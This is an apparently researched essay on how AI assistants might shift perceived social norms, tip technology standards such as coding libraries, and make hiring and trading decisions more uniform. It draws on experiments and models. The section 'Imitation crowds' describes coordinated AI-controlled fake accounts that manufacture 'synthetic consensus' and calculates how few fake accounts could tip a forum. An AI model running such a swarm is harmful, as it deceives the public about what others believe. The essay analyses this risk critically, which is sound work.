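There is a similar gap between actual and perceived support for climate action. Across 125 countries, 69 percent of people would give 1 percent of their income to fight climate change, but people believe that only 43 percent would, according to figures cited in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026). Correcting this belief has had mixed results. *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) found that correcting it made American adults more willing to act.

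A study in 11 countries, *What we think others think and do about climate change*, found that correcting people's underestimates of public support for climate action was largely ineffective. The underestimates ranged from 7.5 points in Indonesia to 20.8 points in Brazil. Learning the true figure made people at most slightly more willing to voice their own opinion, with an effect of 0.05 on a standardised scale (90 percent interval −0.02 to 0.11).

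The review *Misperceptions About Others*, by Bursztyn and Yang (2022), finds that such corrections generally work on beliefs and sometimes change behaviour, though often only immediately afterwards. Powdthavee and Geiger note that they tend to work best where the gap is large. The size of the gap can't be the whole explanation, since Brazil's was nearly as large as Riyadh's. It may also matter that a Saudi husband who expected disapproval had a specific, manageable step to take, while someone who learns that others care about the climate still faces the same costs of acting.

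### How accurately AI systems describe public opinion

In some tests, AI systems have been wrong about the majority by far more than a few points. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) examined nine AI configurations' daily predictions of how voters would rate the candidates during the 2024 US presidential campaign. All nine overstated Kamala Harris's favourability. The median prediction was about 60 percent, some 10 to 15 points above the polls, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo predicted more than 80 percent. Internet access did not reliably help. Errors about Donald Trump were smaller and went in both directions.

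These systems are now out of date, and some others refused to answer, so the nine may not be typical. But a voter who checked one chatbot against another would have got two answers that were wrong in the same direction. If users moved a third of the way towards the median figure, their estimates would shift by three to five points. They would probably move less in a campaign where new polls appear almost daily. On subjects that pollsters rarely cover, they would have less to check the figure against.

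How a language model is asked about public opinion greatly affects the accuracy of its answer. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, compared GPT-4o mini's answers to 84 political questions with a survey of about 60,000 Americans. When they asked the model 20 times to answer as a member of a group, its answers were far too uniform. When they asked it directly how the group's answers would be distributed, the average was closer to the survey's. The spread was then too wide, but the error was a tenth as large. Asking an assistant what most people think is therefore likely to give a better answer than having it simulate individual members of the public.

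AI systems can also overstate whichever opinion leads. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) reports that models consistently overestimated how common the main opinion was within a social group. If 60 percent of a group hold a view and an AI estimates 70, the error would tend to entrench the norm rather than overturn it. The problem could be worse where people hide their views, because much of the writing AI systems learn from is public, and public writing is where preference falsification occurs. An AI could then mistake a norm that most people privately reject for the majority's real opinion.

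Many people and officials will learn what the public thinks from AI summaries, without asking for percentages. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested summaries of 1,000 people's opinions on policy questions, and every model represented minority opinions less well than other opinions. AI also writes some of the opinions that people read. *DOCKET* (2026) compared AI-written and human comments on proposed US regulations. About 60 percent of the claims in the AI comments concerned procedure, compared with 16 percent in the human comments, and fewer than 1 percent of the AI claims drew on personal experience. An agency that received mostly AI-written comments would see a narrower range of views than the public holds.

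### Whether people update on what AI tells them

None of these studies had an AI tell people what the majority thinks and then measured what they believed and did. Indirect evidence suggests that people would respond. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people looked at mock search results on debated issues. Those who saw an AI summary moved towards its position in their attitudes, intentions and policy support.

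An AI could change what people think the majority believes without mentioning the majority. *Misinformation Distorts Perceived Social Consensus, and Interventions Help Correct It* reports that seeing a false claim increases people's belief that others accept it as much as it increases their own belief in it. An assistant that repeats a claim to millions of users may therefore make each of them think it is widely accepted.

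*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) describes experiments in which humans and AI agents settled on shared expressions together. People were less willing to adopt an expression if they thought it came from an AI, and more willing if it was close to the group's norm. Their resistance to AI expressions weakened as they met more agents. In groups with a large share of agents, people were most willing to adopt the agents' expressions and least satisfied with the result.

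### Imitation crowds

The resistance disappears if people don't know they are dealing with AI. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn about groups of AI-controlled accounts that have persistent identities, vary their tone, coordinate towards a goal and adapt to people's responses. Such a swarm could plant the same view in separate communities so that it seems to have independent support everywhere, creating what they call synthetic consensus.

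A small number of fake accounts might be enough to tip a vulnerable population. Suppose people judge how common a behaviour is from a forum with 10,000 real members, 4 percent of whom say they do it. Forty fake accounts that all claim to do it would raise the apparent share to about 4.4 percent. If everyone took that figure at face value, the error would be enough to tip the clustered population. In the critical-mass experiments, the committed minority had to reach about a quarter of the group because participants met and were matched with its members one at a time, whereas fake accounts only have to be seen.

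But the clustered population was chosen to be fragile, and real campaigns have often reached few people. Schroeder and colleagues cite Russia's 2016 Twitter operation, where 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Their argument that AI removes the limits on cost and speed that held back human operators is a forecast, and they label their routes to harm as conditional.

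They also expect people to trust online voices less after learning how many may be fake. This would protect people from fake crowds, but it would also weaken the influence of genuine ones. In Kuran's model, a hidden majority needs believable signs of its size, so a government could benefit from making every such sign look artificial.

### An accurate AI can be a nudge too

In a threshold model, the effect of an AI's answer depends on how far it differs from what people already believe, not on whether it is right. For example, the table assumes that Saudi men who guess 63 percent, when the true figure is 87 percent, move a third of the way towards the AI's answer.

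| AI's answer | AI's error | Men's new estimate | Size of nudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | none | 71% | +8 points |
| 75% | 12 points too low | 67% | +4 points |
| 63% | 24 points too low | 63% | none |
| 50% | 37 points too low | 59% | −4 points |

An AI that was wrong by 12 points would still make the men's beliefs more accurate, and a perfectly accurate one would shift them the most of the four. At the rate found in Riyadh, an eight-point shift in beliefs would raise sign-ups by a little under three points. Wherever pluralistic ignorance is widespread, accurate assistants would push everyone who asks in the same direction, and by more than most of the mild biases considered so far.

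AI assistants may be well placed to change what people think the majority believes. In a later Saudi survey by Bursztyn and colleagues, 59 percent of men said they rarely or very rarely discussed women's work with male friends and relatives. Men who very rarely discussed it misjudged support by 40 points on average, compared with only four points for men who discussed it very often. The lack of discussion may cause the misjudgment or result from it. Either way, a man can ask an AI what his neighbours think without revealing his own opinion to them.

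To correct people's perceptions of what the majority believes, an AI needs to know what the majority believes, which usually requires an anonymous survey. AI may help choose where to run one. Powdthavee and Geiger asked four models to predict people's estimates of how many others in their country would contribute to climate action. Claude 3.5 Haiku was off by about 5 percentage points on average, roughly as good as a statistical model, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by about 15. GPT-4o mini and Gemini underestimated the average gap between real and perceived support, putting it at about 15 points when it was nearly 29. All the models did worse in poorer and less connected countries.

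Accurate information about public opinion can also discourage change. If people overestimate support for a movement, learning the true figure may bring the movement back below its tipping point. And revealing people's private views won't bring about change where too few people want it, as in Kuran's first country.

Simulated people are a poor guide to which hidden majorities would start to dissent openly. YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, placed 20 AI agents in each of 100 scenarios and gave 16 of them a private objection to the group's norm. Depending on the model, 64 to 94 percent of the objectors conformed in public. When one voice openly dissented and asked whether anyone agreed, open opposition rose sharply in 48 percent of scenarios for GPT-4o and in at most 26 percent for each of the other seven models.

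YS concludes that such simulations may make norms look more stable than they are among humans. Most agents still conformed when YS removed the instruction to fit in. The comparison with humans is less secure, because the famous cases, such as the fall of the Berlin Wall, are ones where dissent spread. Kuran's model also allows for many silent majorities that one dissenter cannot move. Telling people how many others agree, as Bursztyn and colleagues did, gives them much more information than one person's dissent does.

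## Can a small early preference in AI systems decide which standard wins?

People also follow others because some things become more useful as more people choose them, which economists call *increasing returns*. A programming language gains tutorials, tools and experienced users as it spreads. A track gauge is more valuable to a railway if more connecting railways use it, as the encyclopedia entry *path dependence* points out. When two such options compete, early choices can decide the winner, and an AI system with a slight preference for one of them could influence many early choices.

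### How a market locks in

The best-known model of this process is by the economist W. Brian Arthur, who set it out in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and developed it in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In the model, people replace an outdated technology one at a time, in random order, and each permanently chooses A or B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each adoption makes the chosen technology more attractive to everyone who comes later.

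At first people follow their own preferences, so A's lead over B goes up or down by one at random. If A happens to get far enough ahead, its accumulated advantages outweigh B's appeal even for people who would otherwise prefer B. Everyone then chooses A, and its lead keeps growing. The same can happen to B, and one of the two is certain to take over the market eventually. The outcome depends on the order of early events, which may be small, a property called *path dependence*. Someone who knew everyone's preferences could calculate each technology's odds but could not predict the winner, and the winner might serve people worse in the long run than the loser would have.

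Suppose an AI assistant persuades one in 25 of the people who prefer B to choose A instead. Then 52 percent of newcomers choose A while the contest is open. The table gives A's chance of winning, using the standard formula for a lopsided coin-toss game.

| Lead that locks in the market | Average number of adopters before lock-in, without bias | A wins, no bias | A wins, 51% choose it | A wins, 52% choose it |
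|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 50% | 60% | 69% |
| 50 | 2,500 | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 50% | 98% | over 99.9% |

A bias matters more the longer a contest stays open, because it accumulates faster than luck does. After 2,500 adopters, luck has typically moved the lead by about 50 either way, while a 52 percent preference for A has added 100 to A's lead. Even 10,000 adopters are a small share of a market that will eventually have millions, so an assistant could settle the contest before most users arrive. An assistant that began to favour A only after B had locked in the market would have very little effect.

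Nobody could detect the bias from a single contest, since A would win half the time without it. But if the same assistant had a one-point preference for one company's product in each of 100 separate contests with a lock-in lead of 50, that company would win about 88 of them.

All of this depends on increasing returns. If popularity made no difference to a technology's appeal, 52 percent of newcomers choosing A would give it 52 percent of the market. Some technologies become less attractive as they spread, such as Arthur's example of hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive once the best dam sites are gone. In this model, two such technologies would end up with equal shares, with or without the bias, because people move away from whichever is ahead.

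### Drawing balls from an urn

Mathematicians study path dependence with an urn containing one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. Each draw is like a newcomer copying a random earlier adopter. Red's share swings widely at first and then settles, because each new ball changes it less. It is equally likely to settle at any level between 0 and 100 percent.

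Suppose 2 percent of newcomers follow an assistant that always recommends red, while the rest copy as before. Red's average share rises from 50 percent to 56 percent after a thousand balls, 61 percent after a million and 66 percent after a billion. After a million balls, red is ahead in about 65 percent of urns instead of half. In theory, red's share eventually reaches 100 percent, but so slowly that no real market would get there.

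The effect is smaller if some people choose on merit. Suppose another 10 percent of newcomers do, and they split evenly between the colours. Copying reproduces the choices of those who don't copy, so red's share settles at its share among them. Of every 12 people who don't copy, two follow the assistant and five choose red on merit, which gives red 58 percent. If 30 percent of newcomers choose on merit, red gets 53 percent. Copying amplifies the assistant's direct effect, which is only one percentage point, but the amplification is smooth and weakens as more people judge for themselves.

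In these urns, a colour's chance of being drawn next rises in step with its share. Ermoliev, Arthur and Kaniovski (1987), in *Path-dependent processes and the emergence of macro-structure*, studied a wider class of urns, in which the chance can rise faster or slower than the share. For example, if the chance is proportional to the square of the share, a colour with 60 percent of the balls is drawn 69 percent of the time. One colour then ends up with almost all the balls, and chance in the early draws decides which colour it is.

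The dividing line in this urn is at 50 percent. If 2 percent of newcomers follow the assistant, the line moves to about 49 percent, which is enough to decide a close contest but too little to help a colour that is far behind. Once blue has won, dislodging it would require the assistant to steer more than 17 percent of newcomers to red.

The urn's rule plays the same role as the threshold distribution F in a crowd, so comparing its curve with the diagonal again shows which shares are stable. In the simple copying urn, the curve is the diagonal, so any share can last. People who choose on merit flatten the curve, which leaves one stable share. A rule that rewards leaders disproportionately makes the curve S-shaped, with a tipping point between two stable shares.

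### Did a worse keyboard win?

Arthur uses the QWERTY keyboard as an example of a bad standard that locked in. Christopher Sholes arranged the keys in 1873 to stop the typing bars of early machines from jamming. Employers then bought QWERTY machines, typists learned the layout and schools taught it. The Dvorak keyboard, invented in 1932 and reportedly 35 percent faster, never displaced it.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this story in 1990, arguing that the evidence for Dvorak's speed was poor because the best-known trial, by the US Navy, was badly designed and August Dvorak was probably involved in it. A later government test found no advantage in retraining typists. They also argued that if a much better keyboard had existed, a manufacturer or a large employer could have profited by paying for the switch.

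This last argument challenges the assumption in Arthur's model that nobody owns either technology and so nobody can subsidise early adopters. How far the argument applies to AI preferences depends on the product. A company with a better payment service can advertise, cut prices or pay customers to switch, but volunteers who maintain a better free software library usually can't. Liebowitz and Margolis's objection is also mainly about whether clearly worse options win. A small AI bias would matter most between options of similar quality, where users lose little but the winner may gain a lot.

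### Songs in parallel worlds

Each historical contest happened only once. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts avoided this problem in 2006 with the Music Lab, a website where people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. In each of two experiments, they assigned people to one of nine separate "worlds". People in eight of them saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. People in the ninth saw no download counts, so their choices measured each song's own appeal.

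When people saw the counts, success was more unequal and varied more from world to world, particularly when the website listed songs by popularity. But according to *Predictability in an unpredictable artificial cultural market* (2009), the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, though any other result was possible.

Part of the effect came from the order of the list. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) reviews later experiments that separated the effect of an item's position from that of social influence. In one, position had twice the impact. In another, ranking by quality while also showing popularity let the best items become blockbusters. An assistant that names a single product gives it a more prominent position than any ranked list could, even if users know nothing about its popularity.

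The strongest evidence against permanent lock-in also comes from the Music Lab. The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt found that as downloads accumulated, songs' popularity became more closely aligned with their appeal in the independent world. This happened in 15 of the 16 worlds where people saw download counts. People's own tastes gradually reduced the effect of early luck.

Self-correction of this kind gives little protection against a lasting AI preference. In the urn where some people choose on merit, the share drifts towards the choices of those who don't copy, whatever happened in the early draws, and those choices include the assistant's recommendations. If the assistant favours the same song in every conversation, the market corrects early accidents, but that song still ends up with too large a share.

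### The same experiment with AI agents

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the Music Lab experiment with 13 AI models in place of people. They generated 48 new songs, which no model could know from its training data, and presented them as titles and lyrics. Each agent had an age, gender, country and favourite genres, and it picked four titles, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each song.

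For every model, the researchers created one independent world of 1,440 agents and 16 worlds of 720 agents who saw how often earlier agents had recommended each song. Eight of these 16 worlds listed the song titles in random order, and the other eight listed the most recommended songs first. The experiment used 168,480 agents in total.

Showing the counts moved every model's recommendations away from its independent judgments. The researchers measured this with *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when each song's share of recommendations matches the independent world and grows as the shares move apart. On average, the AI populations diverged about nine times as far as the human ones when agents saw only the counts, and four times as far when the list was also sorted by popularity. For all 13 models with ordered lists, and for 12 of them with random lists, the choices of the first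 30 agents predicted a song's later success better than its independent appeal did. Among people, this was true only with ordered lists.

More capable models were less susceptible. With lists ordered by popularity, the rank correlation between a model's score on a general intelligence index and its divergence was −0.85, where −1 would mean that every more capable model diverged less. With random lists it was −0.55, which was borderline statistically significant. GPT-5 diverged about as far as people did with ordered lists, while the small model Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far. Three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, were slightly more predictable than people with ordered lists. Newer models have since replaced these, and if the pattern has held, today's best models probably herd less on a task like this.

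But lower susceptibility did not guarantee self-correction. In the human worlds with random layouts, the correlation between a song's popularity and its independent appeal rose from 0.63 in the first half to 0.77 in the second. In the AI populations, the change varied by model and averaged about zero with ordered lists. Longer runs might have allowed some correction.

The comparison with people is loose because people listened to music and could sample as many songs as they liked, while agents read lyrics and always chose four songs. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents choose 12, the divergence shrank, although the main patterns remained. They say that only a matched experiment with people could show how much of the gap comes from the design. Each agent population also consisted of copies of one model, whereas a real market would contain several models and many people.

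### Which software tools do coding assistants choose?

Software is probably the best place to look for these effects, because popular languages and libraries (packages of ready-made code) attract more documentation and users, and AI now makes many of the choices between them. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that AI agents drafted more than 40 percent of the proposed code changes on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, in September 2026, up from 17 percent in March. When a developer asks an agent for a database without naming one, the software ships with whichever one the agent picks, according to Amplifying, which studies agents' choices.

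*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025, also known as "LLMs Love Python") tested eight models that are now out of date. The models used Python for 90 to 97 percent of general programming tasks that did not specify a language. When asked to start five projects for which Python is a poor choice, such as a fast trading platform, they still chose it most often in 23 of 40 combinations of model and project. No model ever used Rust, a language designed for this kind of work. The models also preferred older libraries to newer rivals that were gaining followers on GitHub faster.

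| Task | Established library | How often used | Faster-growing rival | How often used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data calculations | pandas | 58% | Polars | never |
| Web servers | Flask | 88% | FastAPI | 9% |
| Distributed computing | Dask | 52% | Ray | 16% |

A preference for popular tools could reflect what human developers already do. The urn helps to distinguish three kinds of assistant. An assistant that recommends each tool in proportion to its popularity acts like any other copier and favours no tool. One with a fixed preference for a single tool is like the assistant that always recommends red. One that always recommends the current leader has no fixed favourite, but it exaggerates differences in popularity.

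This third kind can turn a shared market into a lopsided one. Suppose 30 percent of newcomers choose between two tools on merit and split evenly, while the other 70 percent pick each tool in proportion to its popularity. The tools eventually have equal shares. If some of the copiers, making up 30 percent of all newcomers, switch to an assistant that always picks the leader, the leader's share settles at 75 percent, and which tool leads depends on early luck.

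Popularity alone does not explain the models' preference for Python. Python did not have the most contributors on GitHub until 2024, so a model trained on an even sample of GitHub's code should have made more varied choices. Twist and colleagues suspect that AI companies favour Python when they select training data or fine-tune their models. When the researchers asked the models to rank the best languages for each of the five projects, the models seldom placed Python near the top, but mostly used it anyway.

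More recent agents also have preferences that don't always match what is popular. In Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, Claude Fable 5 set up new projects without being told which tools to use. It chose Drizzle, a newer database tool, over the better-known Prisma by 13 to 1. In two categories (payments, and automated testing and release), it chose the same product every time. But in 13 of 20 categories, the winner depended on the other software in the project, so a preference measured in one setting may not apply to the whole market.

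Adoption data do not yet show a runaway effect. TypeScript overtook Python and JavaScript as the most-used language on GitHub in August 2025, despite the older models' preference for Python. GitHub's *How AI is reshaping developer choice (and Octoverse data proves it)* attributes changes like this partly to AI, on the theory that developers come to favour technologies that are convenient to use with it. This is plausible, but rankings alone cannot show why a language rose. The top places in the TIOBE language index were largely stable in October 2026, according to *Indice TIOBE d'octobre 2026*. Python ranked first, and Rust, which the older models had ignored, ranked tenth.

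Developers who adopt AI agents also seem to use more programming languages. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, followed 5,346 developers on GitHub. In the month they first used Claude Code, the number of languages they worked in rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9. About two-thirds of the increase remained after the researchers excluded all code that Claude had co-written. Some developers may have adopted Claude Code because they were about to start a project in an unfamiliar language, so the researchers do not claim that it caused the whole increase. The variety of languages in use overall could still fall if everyone adds the same few.

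Agents' preferences may matter less in established projects. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) examined 26,760 code changes written by agents. The changes used a wide range of libraries, but only 1.3 percent added a new one. An agent working on existing code mostly uses the libraries already there. Its preferences should matter most at the start of a project, when increasing returns begin to tie the project to its tools.

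*The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) describes a possible feedback loop in which models write better code with popular frameworks, developers therefore choose those frameworks, and the resulting code becomes training data for later models. It does not establish how much of a framework's success comes from AI and how much from the popularity it already had. A useful test would compare pairs of tools that had similar numbers of users before coding agents spread but are now chosen by agents at very different rates. If the favoured tools gained share in new projects started with agents, but not in those started without them, the agents' preferences would be the likely cause.

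## Do organisations that consult the same AI come to act alike?

If many organisations ask the same few AI systems for advice, they could grow alike without copying one another. Organisations also copy one another, even in matters such as how they arrange their departments, where a choice doesn't become more useful as others adopt it. A software tool, by contrast, spreads partly because each new user makes it more useful to the others.

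### Why organisations copy one another

The standard account of why organisations become alike is *The iron cage revisited* (1983), by the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell. They argued that managers make their organisations more alike even as they try to improve them, and they identified three pressures. Coercive pressure comes from bodies an organisation depends on, such as a government that funds it. Normative pressure comes from the professions, because people with the same training carry the same ideas from one employer to the next. The third, *mimetic isomorphism*, is the tendency of uncertain organisations to copy whatever seems accepted or successful.

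Uncertainty makes organisations more likely to copy each other because they can't work out for themselves what works. If a hospital can measure which of two treatments saves more patients, it has little need to watch other hospitals. But it can't easily tell how many layers of management work best, so it may copy a hospital that looks successful. If the change fails, its managers can point out that other hospitals did the same.

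Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity*, recounts how these pressures combined at WNET, New York's public television station. The station needed government money, which the Reagan administration had cut, and it had to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington. Consultants advised it to replace its many small, independent departments with a more top-down structure, and it came to look like any other broadcaster. DiMaggio and Powell compared consulting firms to Johnny Appleseed, the folk hero who planted apple trees across America, because they spread a few models of organisation wherever they went.

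An AI assistant is like a consultant with an enormous number of clients. Suppose 1,000 universities are deciding whether to merge their small departments, and a mild bias in the assistant persuades 20 of them to do so. If universities ignore one another, the effect ends at 20. If every ten mergers lead eight other universities to follow, the total reaches 100. If every ten lead more than ten others to follow, mergers could spread through most of the sector. Shared advice alone can't produce such a jump, because it involves no feedback between universities. One way to distinguish shared advice from copying is to look at universities that never consult the assistant, since only copying would affect them.

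### Shared advice in hiring

The best evidence that shared advice produces similar decisions comes from recruitment. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained records of about 4.2 million job applications made between 2018 and 2022 from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought, and a model for each job compared their play with that of the employer's current staff. On average, the models recommended 58 percent of a job's applicants.

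Of the people who applied for four jobs, 10 percent received no recommendation for any of them. If rejections were independent and occurred at the average rate, about 3 percent would have received none. Of those who applied for ten jobs, 4 percent received none, also more than expected by chance.

Part of this excess might exist without any shared vendor, because some people suit few jobs. Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an earlier study that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that study, the share of applicants rejected everywhere they applied matched chance almost exactly. But its invented applicants were about equally appealing, so it can't show how often independent recruiters would all turn down a weak one. Pymetrics also reused each person's game results for 330 days, so someone who played badly once was judged on the same results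 by every employer. Still, when the researchers had pymetrics run a sample of 939 applicants through 495 models, every applicant passed at least 52. Applicants would need about 25 applications to be 99.9 percent sure of at least one recommendation, compared with ten if the models' judgments were independent.

These figures describe the vendor's recommendations, not the employers' final choices. Employers probably followed the negative recommendations, since each job attracted 2,404 applications on average, far too many to read. The models were simple classifiers, not chatbots, and each employer had some control over its model because it chose which employees served as examples. Employers that all ask one general-purpose assistant the same question might get answers that vary less.

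Buying from different vendors helps only if their systems make different mistakes, and language models from rival companies share some of theirs. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) studied whether several models trained on the same data can avoid failing the same people. If a model misjudges someone because of random choices made during training, retraining it with different random choices can help. But if the data contain no examples of a small group of qualified people, every model may reject that group however many times developers retrain it. Training each model on separate data would help more. If a model trained on one sample has a 20 percent chance of misjudging a particular applicant, the chance that three models trained on independent samples all do so is 0.8 percent.

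### How a better algorithm can leave every firm worse off

Shared advice can hurt employers as well as applicants. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that employers can lose even if the shared algorithm judges candidates better than any firm's own staff.

In one model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can have its own staff rank the candidates, so that its mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or use an algorithm that gives every customer the same ranking.

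Suppose there are three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own staff rank the best candidate first 57 percent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 percent of the time. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires under one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's ranking models, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order.

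| | Rival uses its own staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own staff | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

The algorithm is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both firms adopt it. Each then hires someone worth 6.18 on average, compared with 6.21 if both had kept using their own staff to choose.

The loss has two causes. A firm that hires second from a shared list must take that list's second choice. With its own list, it would often still get its own first choice, who is better on average than the second choice on either list. The other cause is that a firm with a better algorithm is more likely to take the best candidate from its rival, and it has no reason to consider the harm to its rival.

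The loss in this example is only half a percent, and it occurs only within a narrow range of accuracy. The algorithm must put the best candidate first between about 59.3 and 60.5 percent of the time for adopting it to be each firm's best choice and still harm both. Above that range, its accuracy outweighs the harm from sharing it. Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated a loss of about 4 percent in another example, and of about 0.2 percent in one with three firms. In some versions of their model, sharing makes no difference, and in others a shared list is better than two equally accurate independent ones. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market, concludes that shared advice does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

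This model also contains negative feedback. The algorithm adds much less to a firm's results once its rival has it too, as the two columns of the table show, so firms have less reason to adopt it as it spreads. That makes a runaway switch less likely than in a riot, though a firm may still follow its rivals for fear of looking old-fashioned.

### Trading firms with similar models

Financial regulators have warned repeatedly about similar AI systems, because the same trades made by many firms at once can move prices sharply. A 2024 report by the Financial Stability Board, which advises the G20 governments, warned that common models and data could make trading, lending and pricing more correlated and so worsen market stress, according to Investment Executive. Michael Barr, then the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in February 2025 that generative AI could lead to herding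 and concentrate risk, according to Treasury & Risk's *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets* (2025). Federal Reserve governor Cook also listed more correlated trading among the possible risks in a speech, *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System* (2026).

Sharing a model can make it more likely that many firms sell at once. Suppose 100 firms each have a 5 percent chance of selling by mistake on a given day. On average, five will do so whether or not they share a model. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that 20 or more sell together is about one in ten million. If they all use one model and make the same mistakes, there is a 5 percent chance that all 100 sell.

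Regulators have little data to check how close markets are to this extreme. The Financial Stability Board's (FSB) October 2025 report again included market correlations among the vulnerabilities that AI might create, according to the FSB's summary. Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) reports that the board described authorities' monitoring as at an "early stage" and considered correlations particularly hard to track. But when its chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to G20 finance ministers in August 2026, his warning about AI centred on cyberattacks (FSB, 2026).

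The most direct experiment on herding is more reassuring, though it tests only imitation. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated a laboratory study of 32 financial professionals, using four AI models instead of people. Each trader received a private signal about whether an asset's value was high or low and could see how earlier traders had acted. The models followed their private signal in 61 to 97 percent of decisions, compared with 46 to 51 percent for the professionals. Information cascades accounted for 0 to 9 percent of the models' decisions and about 20 percent of the professionals'. When the models ignored their signal, they traded against the crowd.

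The models sometimes gave too little weight to past trades, which can contain useful information. Given extra guidance on how to maximise profit, they ignored their signals when that was more profitable, but they remained reluctant to follow the crowd. Hansen and Lee expect financial institutions to adapt their systems in a similar way. The models they tested, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3, are well out of date.

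A trader who relies on private information adds stability only if that information differs from everyone else's. If a thousand firms ask one model to interpret the same news, they all trade together, though each may believe it is acting on its own analysis. Hansen and Lee set this problem aside, but one of their tests suggests how it could arise. As traders, the models handled coloured signals well when green meant the asset was probably valuable and red meant it probably was not. They made very few rational decisions when the researchers swapped the meanings, and firms that shared a model would share a quirk like this.

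Firms that make the same trades can affect each other through prices, even if none imitates another. Selling lowers the price, and a lower price can force firms that borrowed against the asset to sell as well. If every 1 percent fall triggers enough sales to lower the price by another half percent, the total fall is twice the original. If it triggers enough to lower the price by another 1 percent or more, the fall continues until the forced sellers run out. Financial advice from AI could therefore cause a sharp fall in a fragile market even if its direct effect on each firm were small.

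Individual investors may receive similar advice too. *One Size Fits None* (2026) fitted simple statistical models to the portfolios that AI systems recommended. Most of the systems recommended shares to clients who described themselves as aggressive and bonds to those who described themselves as cautious, and gave little weight to income. Stated risk tolerance accounted for 57 to 88 percent of the predictive weight. Letting the systems search the web reduced their reliance on it, but unevenly. The results don't show how many clients follow the recommendations.

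### Votes, ratings and other cut-offs

Many institutions have fixed cut-offs, so a small push can also cause an abrupt change without any feedback. A candidate with one more vote than a rival wins the seat. A committee one member short of its quorum cannot make decisions, and a bond that drops a grade may no longer qualify for funds that hold only highly rated debt. Pymetrics also used a cut-off, recommending only applicants who scored above 0.5.

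Suppose sides A and B compete in 1,000 contests, and the margins follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If a shared AI bias moves one voter in 200 from B to A in every contest, each margin shifts one point towards A. This changes the result in every contest that B would have won by less than a point, which is about 40 of them.

| Shift in every margin towards A | Contests that flip to A | Contests that flip to B |
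|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 20 | 0 |
| 1 point | 40 | 0 |
| 2 points | 79 | 0 |
| 5 points | 191 | 0 |

Each contest that flips changes abruptly, but the total grows almost in proportion to the bias, as it did for communities with evenly spread tipping points. If each contest instead received its own one-point push in a random direction, about 40 would still flip, but about 20 would go each way, so the totals would hardly change.

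American guidelines on job discrimination set a real cut-off. A group's selection rate can prompt scrutiny if it is less than four-fifths of the most selected group's rate. Across all pymetrics jobs, the models recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the cut-off. When Bommasani and colleagues tested each job separately, about 11 percent of jobs fell below the cut-off for Black applicants. Those jobs received 26 percent of all applications from Black applicants.

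The effect of a shared influence stops being proportional to its size if many cases sit just on one side of a cut-off, as they might if organisations aim to barely meet a requirement. Suppose 1,000 companies have normally distributed scores that average two points above a lender's minimum, with a standard deviation of one point. About 23 start below the minimum. If a shared rating model lowers every score by one point, the total below the minimum rises to about 159, and if it lowers them by two points, the total rises to about 500.

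One cut-off can also depend on the results of many others. If the 1,000 contests are independent and decide the seats in a single parliament, A has an even chance of a majority without the bias. A one-point shift gives A about 540 seats on average and a 99 percent chance of a majority. Real elections are less sensitive, because a change in the national mood moves many seats together. If that mood varies by about three points from one election to the next, the same shift raises A's chance of a majority only to about 63 percent.

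## What do simulations of people with a biased AI adviser show?

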